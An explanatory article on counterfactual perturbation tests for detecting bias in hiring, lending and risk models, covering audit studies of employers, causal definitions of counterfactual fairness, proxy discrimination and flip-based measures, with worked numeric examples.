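# Counterfactual Perturbation Tests for Biased Predictions

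## What the test does and where it comes from

A counterfactual perturbation test checks whether a model's prediction about a person depends on race, sex or another characteristic that should not affect the decision. The tester changes one feature of a case that states or hints at the characteristic, keeps everything else the same, and runs the model on both versions. If the prediction changes by more than chance would explain, the feature influenced it. The test works on models that use tabular data and on language models, which process text such as CVs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity Analysis for Fairness*, a short guide to the technique, describes typical uses such as altering only the postcode on a loan application, swapping male for female names on job applications, and moving a patient's address between richer and poorer areas to see whether a model allocates care differently.

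Some vocabulary first. The *prediction* is whatever the model returns, such as a probability of default, a score for a CV, or a plain "yes" or "no". The *decision* is what an organisation does with the prediction, often by comparing it with a threshold. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or religion, on which decisions should not turn. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it, as a postcode can stand in for race in a segregated city. The *base input* is the case as the model first receives it, and the *changed input* (or counterfactual input) is the copy in which the tester has altered the suspect feature. Writing f for the model, the quantity of interest is the *shift*:

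shift = f(changed input) − f(base input)

An invented hiring model scores CVs from 0 to 1, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.60 or more. The first applicant's CV scores 0.64 under the name Greg Baker and 0.58 under the name Jamal Jones. The shift is 0.58 − 0.64 = −0.06, and it is also a *flip*, a change in the decision, because the score crosses the threshold. The second applicant's CV goes from 0.41 to 0.38 under the same swap, a shift of −0.03. This is not a flip, since the employer rejects the CV either way. Over the two applicants, the *net shift*, the average with signs kept, is −0.045, and the *flip rate* is one in two. If the second score had risen by 0.06 instead, the net shift would be zero, which would hide the name's effect on both scores.

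Real tests follow the same procedure with a few additions. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an evaluation of models that score CVs, adds a single demographic signal to each CV, either as an explicit line at the top or through the candidate's name. The altered CV replaces the original in its pool of candidates, and the model scores it while the other candidates' scores stay fixed. The pool matters because employers often hire from a ranking, where the same drop in score might move one candidate down ten places and another none.

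### Experiments on human decision-makers

The test's design is much older than the models it is now used on. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sent out matched testers to study how sellers and landlords treated minority home buyers and renters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice*, describe a later, very elaborate example in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers worked in pairs that differed in race or sex. They followed a script, wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men did.

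No two live testers are identical, however long they train, and testers who know what the study is about may let that affect their behavior. They are also expensive, so samples stay small. In a *correspondence study*, instead of using testers, the researcher sends matched written applications that differ, on average, only in a signal of group membership.

The best-known of these studies is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and within each quality level they randomly chose which résumé got a distinctively White name and which a distinctively Black one. Employers called back 9.65% of the White-named applicants and 6.45%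 of the Black-named ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. A White-named applicant therefore needed about 10 applications for each callback, and a Black-named applicant about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

The breakdown by advertisement is less famous but more useful for designing a test. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, nearly always because they called nobody. Some 8.4% favoured the White-named applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black-named ones. Individual decisions therefore went both ways, even though the overall direction is beyond serious doubt. The gap was also larger for better résumés. Better credentials raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

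Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively White name on the other. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

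The researchers applied to each company many times, so they could also see how much companies differed. The fifth of companies with the worst racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. The average sex gap was close to zero because companies that favoured men roughly offset those that favoured women, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies.

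The callback gap also varies with the kind of job. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Black men faced a callback gap of 5.1 points in management jobs but 1.7 points in office and administrative support, so a gap measured on one set of vacancies does not reliably predict the gap on another.

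In these experiments, sending one employer the same résumé under two names would have revealed the test, so the applications each employer received also differed in other ways. The researchers relied on random assignment to even out those differences over thousands of cases. They could estimate the average effect of the name very well, but could not tell what a particular employer would have done with a particular applicant under another name.

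### What a model makes easier, and what it does not

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that anyone with access to a screening algorithm can find out how its decision would have differed had some feature of the applicant been different. A manager asked the same question may lie or be honestly mistaken, since people often do not know why they chose as they did. A model keeps no record of the first version of a CV unless someone supplies one, so a tester can submit both versions and measure the change in the model's output for each individual. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms lose this advantage unless regulation requires organisations to keep their algorithms and training data and to open them to examination.

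Testing a model takes far less labour than testing employers. In a New York Times essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Mullainathan likened his résumé study to a covert operation, with faxes, voicemail boxes and months of work before there was one data point to analyse. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and his co-authors to 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical apart from the name. This produced 672,672 answers on race alone, about eight times the number of applications in Kline's experiment.

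The oldest model in the set, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned yes for only the White-named profile in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named profile in 443. The flip rate is 1,396 out of 24,024, or 5.8%, while the net gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 points in favour of White names. This is the same size as the gap Kline and his co-authors found among human employers. But the models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one of up to 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Studies of human employers are therefore not a reliable way to predict a model's behaviour, and the model itself has to be tested.

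The hardest part of the work is choosing a change that means what the tester wants it to mean. If the change is badly chosen, running the test more times only gives a more precise answer to the wrong question. To test for racial bias, for example, the tester has to decide what it means for two people to be identical except for race. The researchers in the car study matched clothes and behaviour but not accents. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that choice can be defended because accent is part of what people understand race to be, but it is a choice about a contested social question that no amount of data can settle. Names raise the same difficulty because, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) observes, a name seldom signals only one attribute.

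Laboratory results are also less direct evidence about hiring than field results. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks from employers filling real vacancies, though a callback is only the first step towards a job. Gao and colleagues wrote their own instructions to the models, so an employer using the same model with different instructions, or with a person reviewing the results, might get different decisions.

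### Three findings that go by the name of bias

People call a model biased when it uses a protected attribute directly, when it uses a proxy for one, or when groups simply end up with different outcomes. A perturbation test responds differently to each.

The simplest case is direct use, where the model receives the applicant's sex, as a column in a table or a line in a CV, and uses it to make its prediction. Changing only that entry will reveal the dependence.

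Proxy use is harder to detect because the tester has to know which features to change. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites the internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Editing an entry marked "sex" could leave such a tool's score unchanged, so the tester would have to suspect the word "women's" and change it. If the score doesn't shift, that rules out the feature tested but provides little evidence about the others.

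Outcomes can differ between groups without a shift of either kind. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) revisits *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company considered employees for promotion only if they had a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black workforce, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. In a perturbation test of that rule, changing an employee's race on file while keeping their schooling the same would never change the decision. Changing the diploma could, but this would only confirm that the rule uses diplomas, which was already known. The objection to the rule rested on who had diplomas and whether diplomas predicted good work, and the rule itself contains neither piece of information.

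Kleinberg and colleagues describe a subtler case, a hypothetical estate agency whose algorithm treats otherwise similar men and women alike, so the shift is again zero. Its designers trained it to predict sales in an employee's first year, a target that puts women at a disadvantage, whereas sales over two years would not. The disparity comes from the designers' choice of target, which they made before the model existed.

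### Why the test is not a comparison of selection rates

The more familiar check on a hiring system compares selection rates, the share of applicants the system picks from each group. A perturbation test instead compares the system's prediction for each person with its prediction for an altered copy of that person. The two methods can disagree completely.

Suppose a model selects everyone with at least five years' experience, and that 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants have it. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, but changing the sex on any of the 200 applications does not shift the model's prediction. A second model deducts 5 points from women's test scores, then selects everyone with 70 or more. If the women in the pool score exactly 5 points higher than the men across the whole range, the selection rates are equal, but a perturbation test would still find a 5-point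 penalty on every woman.

Analysts who have only records of past decisions try to bring the gap between groups closer to a shift by adjusting for other differences between the groups. The result depends heavily on what they adjust for, as Jung and colleagues show with 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, a raw gap of 13 to 14 points. Adjusting for everything on the officers' forms shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 points, but this understates the disparity that risk cannot justify, because the forms include items such as "furtive movements" that are correlated with race and barely predict weapons. Adjusting only for the estimated risk that the person was carrying a weapon widens the gap to about 15 points, because officers frisked White people less often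 even though the White people they stopped were on average more likely to be carrying one. None of these figures is a shift, since nobody can rerun a police stop with a different pedestrian.

Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly objected that survey data om ​it things employers see about applicants, so two workers who look alike in a survey may look quite different to the person hiring. A perturbation test avoids this problem because the tester writes both versions of the case. However, it can't show who actually applies, who gets selected, or whether the criteria are justified.

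### Systematic and unjustified

The most troublesome ambiguity in the word "bias" is between a systematic shift and unfair treatment. A model is biased in the first sense if changing a feature moves its predictions systematically in some direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense without being unjust. A decision is biased in the second sense if it treats somebody worse without adequate reason. The test measures only the first kind of bias, so it would detect bias in a model that estimates breast cancer risk if the estimate changed a lot when the tester changed the patient's sex, even though the estimate should change.

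Even in hiring, the same measured shift can fit very different moral descriptions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a 2015 experiment in which American science faculty preferred female candidates for tenure-track posts by two to one. That preference could come from hostility to men, a wish to make up for past disadvantage, a university's financial incentives, or the belief that a woman who had reached the same CV against greater obstacles was probably the abler candidate. Whether a shift is unjustified depends on the purpose of the decision, the reasons behind it, and the law. Gao and colleagues go further, writing that a screener which systematically favours either group fails a basic requirement of equal treatment. Many readers will share this view of how hiring ought to work, but it was not derived from the 24,024 pairs.

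## Deciding what the changed input should represent

A tester who suspects that a lending model disadvantages Black applicants will want to compare an application with "the same" application from a White person, which can mean at least three things. The tester can change only the entry for race, or change a proxy for race, such as the address. They can also estimate what the application would have looked like if the applicant had always been White, including any resulting differences in pay and housing. These changes test for different things, so their results can differ even for the same applicant and model.

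Take an invented lender that scores applicants by the formula

score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 12 if the applicant lives in a listed district

The listed districts are those the lender considers risky. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. A Black applicant who earns 50 and lives in a listed district scores 40 + 25 − 12 = 53, so the lender turns her down.

Changing her race on the form doesn't change her score, since the formula doesn't use race. Moving her to an unlisted district raises her score to 65, enough for approval. The last version is harder because it requires an assumption about what else would differ if she were White. Suppose that being Black lowers a person's income by 6 and also determines whether they live in a listed district. As a White applicant, she would then have earned 56 and lived in an unlisted district, for a score of 40 + 28 = 68. Her score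 therefore rises by 0, 12 or 15 points, depending on which version is used.

### Changing only the protected attribute

The zero is correct, but anyone could have predicted it from the list of inputs. It supports the claim that the formula does not use race directly. To make that claim, the tester must know the inputs but doesn't need a theory of how race affects people's lives.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, object to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair as long as it makes no explicit use of protected attributes, because proxies can remain among the inputs. They used survey data on 21,790 students at 163 US law schools to predict first-year grades. One model used race, sex, the admission test score and earlier grades, and another left out race and sex. Changing race alone could not have changed the second model's predictions.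 But when the researchers also let the test score and earlier grades change, as their causal assumptions implied, changing race shifted the predictions of both models, though less in the one without race. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had only a weak effect on scores and grades in the data.

### Setting a proxy to another value

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prefer to work with proxies, partly because changing someone's race is hard even to conceive of, while changing a name or an address is a definite operation. By their criterion, a prediction R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

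Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The criterion requires the predictions to have the same distribution across the population whichever value the tester gives to everyone's proxy. The lender fails because every applicant would score 12 points lower in a listed district than in an unlisted one.

The "do" means that a feature is set rather than merely observed. Suppose White incomes average 52 and Black incomes 46. Applicants outside the listed districts then average 66 points and those inside average 51, a gap of 15. But 3 of those points come from income, and the people inside earn less because of their race, not their address. Writing do(district = listed) means assigning the address regardless of race. Incomes stay the same, so the gap falls to 12 points.

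Under this criterion, the operation sets the proxy but lets anything the proxy causes change too. If living in a listed district itself cut incomes by 4, say because there are few good jobs nearby, moving the applicant out would raise her income to 54 and her score to 67. Kilbertus and colleagues give a separate definition for comparing people whose other features are the same. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of competing definitions, Tschantz (2022) calls the effect with other inputs fixed "influence" and the effect with all its consequences the "total effect", and shows that either can occur without the other.

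They can even point in opposite directions. Suppose the district still lowers its residents' incomes by 4 thousand, but the lender drops the district from its formula. Changing only the address now has no effect, but the total effect is still 2 points against residents because their incomes are lower. If the lender instead adds a 2-point bonus for living in a listed district, the bonus cancels the loss and the formula satisfies the criterion, but a tester who changes only the address will find a 2-point shift in favour of listed districts. Kilbertus and colleagues derive the general rule for linear models. If the model gives income a weight of λ, and the proxy changes income by β, the proxy's own weight must be −λβ to satisfy the criterion.

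The original 12-point shift supports the claim that the lender takes 12 points off this applicant because of where she lives. That claim needs no assumptions about society if the tester holds income fixed, but if the tester lets income change with the district, they have to know how much the district affects it. Either way, connecting the 12 points to race requires separate evidence that the district carries information about race.

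### Changing group membership and everything that follows from it

Like a net shift, an average effect over a population can hide opposite effects on individuals, so Kusner and colleagues apply their own criterion, *counterfactual fairness*, person by person. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with features x in group a,

Pr(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

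for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. A is the protected attribute, and U stands for the unobserved factors that, together with A, produced the person's features. The left side describes the person as she is. The right side describes her with the same unobserved factors but in the other group.

To calculate the right side, the tester needs a *structural causal model*, a set of equations stating how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved factors. Two equations are enough for the loan applicant:

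income = 52 − 6 × B + u

listed district = B

Here B is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, B = 1 in the second equation means that the person lives in a listed district, and u covers everything else that affects pay. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the unobserved factors (the technical name is "abduction"). She is Black and earns 50, so 50 = 52 − 6 + u, which makes u = 4. She earns 4 thousand more than the average Black applicant.
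2. Alter the attribute ("action"). Set B to 0 and leave u at 4.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it ("prediction"). Her income becomes 52 + 4 = 56, her district is unlisted, and her score is 68.

The data often don't determine u exactly, so the inference step gives a probability distribution over its possible values. This is why the definition compares probabilities rather than single scores.

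The 15-point shift supports the claim that she would have got the loan if she had been White, which is what most people have in mind when they complain of discrimination. But only 12 of the 15 points come from the lender's deduction. The other 3 come from a pay gap that existed before she applied. The claim also depends on every number in the two equations. Comparing her with a real White applicant who earns 50 would not replace the calculation, because in this model that person's u is −2.

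A model can pass this test but fail the simpler one, which changes only the race entry. Suppose the lender ignores the district and adds 3 points for Black applicants. The applicant scores 40 + 25 + 3 = 68. She would also score 68 as a White applicant earning 56, but changing only her race entry lowers her score to 65.

Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for an imaginary car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do people of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone therefore overcharges people of that race. Adding race to a linear pricing formula corrects this, because the weight on race cancels the effect of race on the choice of colour. A test that changes only the race entry would find no bias in the unfair formula, which doesn't use race, but would wrongly flag the corrected one.

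Descriptions of counterfactual fairness often blur this distinction. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) says it requires the prediction to stay the same when demographic information changes and the other attributes stay constant. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) introduce it the same way in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. But under the definition by Kusner and colleagues, features that depend on race have to change along with it. Readers of an audit that reports a "counterfactual" result should check whether the other features changed.

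### Which routes of influence are acceptable

Whether the 3 points from income should count against the lender is a question about values. Kilbertus and colleagues use the term *resolving variable* for a feature that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, the university admitted a smaller share of women than of men. But women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. If the choice of department is considered the applicant's own responsibility, then department is a resolving variable, and gender's influence on admission is a problem only when it doesn't operate through department.

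Kusner and colleagues reach the same judgment about Berkeley and offer a version of their criterion to match. Features on acceptable routes keep their actual values, and the tester recomputes only the rest. In the loan example this choice can decide the outcome:

| What the tester changes | Income | Listed district? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base input) | 50 | Yes | 53 | Reject |
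| Race entry only | 50 | Yes | 53 | Reject |
| District only | 50 | No | 65 | Approve |
| Race and all its consequences | 56 | No | 68 | Approve |
| Race, with income as a resolving variable | 50 | No | 65 | Approve |
| Race, with district as a resolving variable | 56 | Yes | 56 | Reject |

Someone who thinks lenders may fairly consider income will accept the 65. Someone who thinks people choose their districts freely but the pay gap is unjust will get 56, and the prediction will not flip.

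Kilbertus and colleagues describe two attitudes to such choices. A sceptic objects to every route from race to the decision unless somebody can justify a feature along it. A benevolent observer accepts every route except those that run through a proxy. The sceptic would want the use of income justified, while the benevolent observer would question only the use of district. More data won't necessarily settle the matter. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that two different causal structures can generate identical data even though, given the same resolving variable, only one of them contains discrimination.

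### What counts as proxy discrimination

Researchers disagree about what "proxy discrimination" means, so reporting the 12-point shift under that name would be ambiguous. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) adopts Tschantz's distinction between proxy *capacity*, how well a feature can reveal the protected attribute, and proxy *use*, how far the feature drives the prediction. A photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a system that processes photographs doesn't necessarily use that capacity to anyone's disadvantage. A perturbation test measures use, and the disagreement is mostly about what else is required for proxy discrimination.

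Tschantz finds it too broad to treat any feature that correlates with race as a proxy for it, as some writers do, because most features correlate with race at least weakly. The correlation also depends on the population. It might be strong in the United States as a whole, absent in Georgia, and strong in Atlanta. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

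Kilbertus and colleagues count something as a proxy only if the protected attribute causally influences it. Tschantz thinks this leaves out clear cases. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Healthcare costs don't cause that willingness, but the question still works as a proxy because good health leads to both willingness and low costs.

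The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whose definition Weerts and colleagues discuss, say that proxy discrimination occurs when a feature predicts the outcome because the protected attribute affects that outcome. For example, if women drive more safely and more often work part-time, an insurer that uses part-time work to predict claims is using it as a proxy for sex. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary might disadvantage religious applicants if education both widens vocabulary and weakens religious belief. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because vocabulary is useful as an indicator of education.

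In older American usage, "proxy discrimination" implied intent. The standard example is redlining, in which businesses refused services to neighbourhoods because of who lived there. According to Tschantz, authors now tend to treat intent as making proxy discrimination worse, not as a condition for it.

The lender's list could meet some of these definitions and not others. It correlates perfectly with race, and residents lose 12 points because of it. For Prince and Schwarcz, the answer would depend on why people in the listed districts default more often. The list is a proxy for race if racial discrimination at work makes it harder for them to repay, but it may not be if they default more because a local factory closed. If the definition requires intent, the answer depends on what the lender intended when it drew up the list. The test measures the same 12-point shift in all of these cases,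 so a tester who reports proxy discrimination has to say which definition applies and bring evidence from outside the test. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct, and that research that tries to eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either use an artificially narrow definition or disallow almost all classification.

### When the causal model is wrong

A causal model can be wrong about which features the protected attribute affects. If the tester assumes that race does not affect income, the loan applicant's counterfactual score falls from 68 to 65. If they also assume that race does not affect where she lives, it falls to 53 and no longer differs from her actual score, even though the lender's formula has not changed.

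In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) measured how much causal assumptions matter. They generated 1,000 artificial records with a protected attribute and two other features, and trained a simple classifier on the two features. They then used an algorithm to infer causal models from 100 random resamples of the data, and tested the classifier under each model. When they specified only that the protected attribute came before the other features, 58% of the people the classifier had rejected would have been accepted had they belonged to the other group. When they ruled out any direct effect of the attribute on one of the features, the figure was 0.4%. With no background knowledge, the average was about 20%, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 60%, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

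Similar disagreements arise with real data. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Rho and colleagues inferred a causal model of its scores from data and stated assumptions, allowing for unmeasured causes. In their model, race had no effect on the score, so COMPAS counted as counterfactually fair by race. But they estimated that the probability of a high score differed by 23 to 28 percentage points between African-American and other defendants, entirely through factors correlated with race but not caused by it. They argue that people should regard this difference as unfair. A tester who reported only counterfactual fairness would miss it. For sex, the estimated effect through criminal history and the current charge ranged from −6 to +17 points, so the data could not establish its direction.

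Valério and colleagues used the same court records but let race affect criminal history. They trained three classifiers of their own, without race as an input. Among White defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 27% and 42% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been African-American. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for COMPAS, because COMPAS is a different model. But much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether race can affect a person's criminal record.

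Leaving out an unmeasured cause leads to a similar error. Suppose the lender's Black applicants come from a poorer region than its White applicants, and that region, not race, determines the district and accounts for 4 of the 6 thousand in lost income. A tester who doesn't know about region will attribute the district and the full income loss to race. But race itself accounts for only 2 thousand, so the applicant would have earned 52 thousand as a White person and still lived in a listed district. Her score would have been 40 + 26 − 12 = 54, and the lender would still have rejected her.

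Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, propose a way to work out how bad such an error could be. They build a predictor that is counterfactually fair if there are no hidden common causes. They then assume that hidden causes make the unobserved factors behind different features correlate, up to a chosen strength, and calculate the largest average squared difference this could cause between actual and counterfactual predictions.

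In the law-school data and in a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, the gap generally grew with the assumed correlation. The gap stayed smaller than the unfairness of ordinary predictors trained with or without race, but the researchers measured that unfairness differently, as the distance from the fair predictor's outputs. A tester can also use the method to find how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the verdict, then ask experts whether that strength is plausible.

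Even a complete list of causes would leave some uncertainty about individuals. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same data, including data from experiments. For example, the average gap is the same whether being Black costs every applicant 6 thousand or costs half of them 12 thousand and the other half nothing. If race still determines the district, the loan applicant would have scored 68 as a White person in the first case, and either 71 or 65 in the second. The lender would have approved her at any of these scores, so in this example the change in the decision is better supported than the size of the change in her score.

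## Finding the features that may stand in for a protected attribute

The lender in the loan example had one suspicious input, its list of districts. A real credit or hiring model may use hundreds of inputs, so a tester needs a shortlist of likely proxies before changing any of them. People who know the field can name some. The tester can find others statistically, by comparing each feature with the protected attribute or by training a classifier to predict the attribute from all the features together.

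### Drawing up the shortlist

Lenders will suspect postcodes as proxies, and recruiters will suspect first names. Experts can also judge whether a feature is relevant to the decision, which no statistic measures. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, give the example of height, which may be a fair criterion for hiring a firefighter but would probably be a proxy for sex when hiring a chief executive. They also warn that models can pick up proxies that nobody would think of.

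The simplest statistical check is the correlation between each feature and the protected attribute. Mutual information is a more general measure, which also picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line. For a feature X and a protected attribute A, it is

I(X; A) = Σ p(x, a) log₂ [ p(x, a) / ( p(x) p(a) ) ]

summed over every combination of values. It is 0 if X carries no information about A. If A has two equally common values and X reveals A completely, it is 1 bit.

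Both measures can miss a rare value that reveals a person's protected attribute. Suppose half of 10,000 applicants are women, and 50 of the women but none of the men list membership of a women's engineering network. The entry reveals the sex of those 50 with certainty, but over all applicants its correlation with sex is only 0.07 and its mutual information with sex is only 0.005 bits.

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) documents this problem in the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records, which researchers use to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Mutual information flags "relationship" as a proxy for sex and "native country" as a proxy for race, but doesn't show which entries are responsible. A test of individual values traced the link with sex to "husband" and "wife". For Asian and Pacific Islander people, the same test flagged "China", "India" and "Vietnam",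 but "United States" had higher mutual information than any of them, so a tester who chose the entry with the highest mutual information would have changed the wrong one.

Checking features one at a time also misses combinations that reveal a protected attribute. Suppose half the women at a company work days in the warehouse and half work nights in the office, while half the men work days in the office and half work nights in the warehouse. Half of each sex works nights and half works in the warehouse, so neither shift nor location has any correlation or mutual information with sex, but the two together always reveal it. A more realistic example from *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) is browsing history, which can reveal a person's gender through many small clues.

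Features that each predict a protected attribute weakly can predict it more accurately together. For example, if nine yes/no features each match a person's sex 60% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, each has a correlation of 0.2 with sex, low enough to pass many screening rules. A majority vote of the nine predicts a person's sex correctly 73% of the time.

Training a classifier to predict the protected attribute can detect features that reveal it in combination. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained three types of classifier to predict sex from the Adult data after removing sex and marital status. The classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.94. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect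 separation. They then removed the other protected attributes and every feature with a correlation above 0.35 with any of them, which left only education, occupation, type of employer, working hours, and capital gains and losses. The AUC was still 0.79 to 0.80.

The 0.94 is less surprising than it looks, because the fuller data still contained "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife". The 0.79 is better evidence that combinations matter, but it doesn't mean the classifier could identify most individuals' sex with confidence. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 68% for calling everyone a man.

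These figures measure the features' proxy capacity, not how much the income model uses it. Removing every feature with proxy capacity is not always practical, although *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. Goethals and colleagues point out that in some datasets every feature correlates with the protected attribute, and that some features, such as field of study in hiring, are too informative to remove. The tester therefore needs to know which of the suspected proxies affect decisions.

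### Counterfactual flips

Cornacchia and colleagues run the perturbation test in reverse. They change whatever it takes to turn a refusal into an approval, then check whether the applicant now looks like a member of the other group. For a lending model that doesn't receive the applicant's sex, the procedure is:

1. Train a separate classifier to predict sex from the same features that the lending model uses.
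2. Select the applicants whom the lending model refused and whose sex the classifier predicts correctly.
3. For each of them, generate a set of changed inputs that the lending model approves, keeping the changes small. The researchers used DiCE, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to generate 100 per person.
4. Run the sex classifier on the changed inputs and calculate the share that it assigns to the other sex.

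This share is the applicant's *counterfactual flips* score:

CFlips = (changed inputs assigned to the other group) / (all changed inputs for that person)

A flip here means a change in the predicted sex, since every changed input has already reversed the decision. In the researchers' example, a bank refuses a loan to Anna, a young researcher with a new permanent contract. The tool adjusts her length of employment, income and regular transactions until the bank's model approves her, and the sex classifier then labels her changed profile male. If the classifier labelled 80 of her 100 changed inputs male, her score would be 80%. If refused women averaged 80% and refused men 10%, the flip gap would be 70 percentage points.

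Cornacchia and colleagues calculated the gap for ten income models trained on the Adult data without sex or marital status. They compared it with the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between men and women in how often the model correctly identifies those who earn more than $50,000. The table shows both gaps, in percentage points, for seven of the ten models. The last three listed use methods designed to reduce bias during training.

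| Income model | Equal-opportunity gap | Flip gap, synthetic changed inputs | Flip gap, real people as changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.5 | 67 | 76 |
| Decision tree | 7.6 | 70 | 77 |
| Random forest | 2.2 | 73 | 77 |
| XGBoost | 6.4 | 70 | 78 |
| Linear fair risk minimisation | 1.9 | 32 | 68 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.0 | 8 | 54 |
| Fair classification | 24.5 | 39 | 36 |

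The two measures often rank models differently. The random forest has one of the smallest equal-opportunity gaps and one of the largest flip gaps, while adversarial debiasing has the smallest flip gap in the synthetic column and the second-largest equal-opportunity gap. This can happen because the equal-opportunity gap concerns the high earners whom the model correctly identifies, while the flip gap concerns what would have to change about the people it rejects.

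The gap also depends on how the changed inputs are generated. DiCE can invent new records or pick similar people from the dataset whom the model approves, and for adversarial debiasing this choice moves the gap from 8 to 54 points. The basic score also gives a distant changed input as much weight as a close one. The companion paper *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a version that ranks the changed inputs and gives more weight to those near the top.

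The result can also depend on the sex classifier. When the model tested was a support-vector machine, all three classifiers gave a flip gap of about 74 points on the full Adult data. On the reduced data, they gave 18, 67 and 86 points, although they were almost equally good at predicting sex. For logistic regression, removing the correlated features lowered the gap from 67 to 40 points when measured with one classifier and raised it from 67 to 86 with another. A tester who used only one of these classifiers could have reported either that the removal reduced the gap or that it increased it.

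### What a flip gap is evidence of

A model that relies on a single justified feature can produce the largest possible gap, even though Cornacchia and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign of discrimination. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least 60 thousand, and men in the area earn more on average. The best available sex classifier labels anyone who earns more than 50 thousand as a man.

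The refused women whom the classifier labels correctly all earn 50 or less. They need at least 60 to be approved, and at that income the classifier labels them as men, so their score is 100%. The refused men whom it labels correctly earn between 50 and 60. They also need at least 60, and the classifier still labels them as men at that income, so their score is 0%. The flip gap is 100 points, even though the lender treats a man and a woman with the same income identically.

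The Adult results are open to the same objection. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the share who do is 20 points higher among the men in the data than among the women. Any reasonably accurate model will tend to approve profiles that are more common among men. A large flip gap supports the claim that the changes that turn a refusal into an approval involve features that differ between the sexes. Whether those features are objectionable proxies depends on what they are and why the model uses them.

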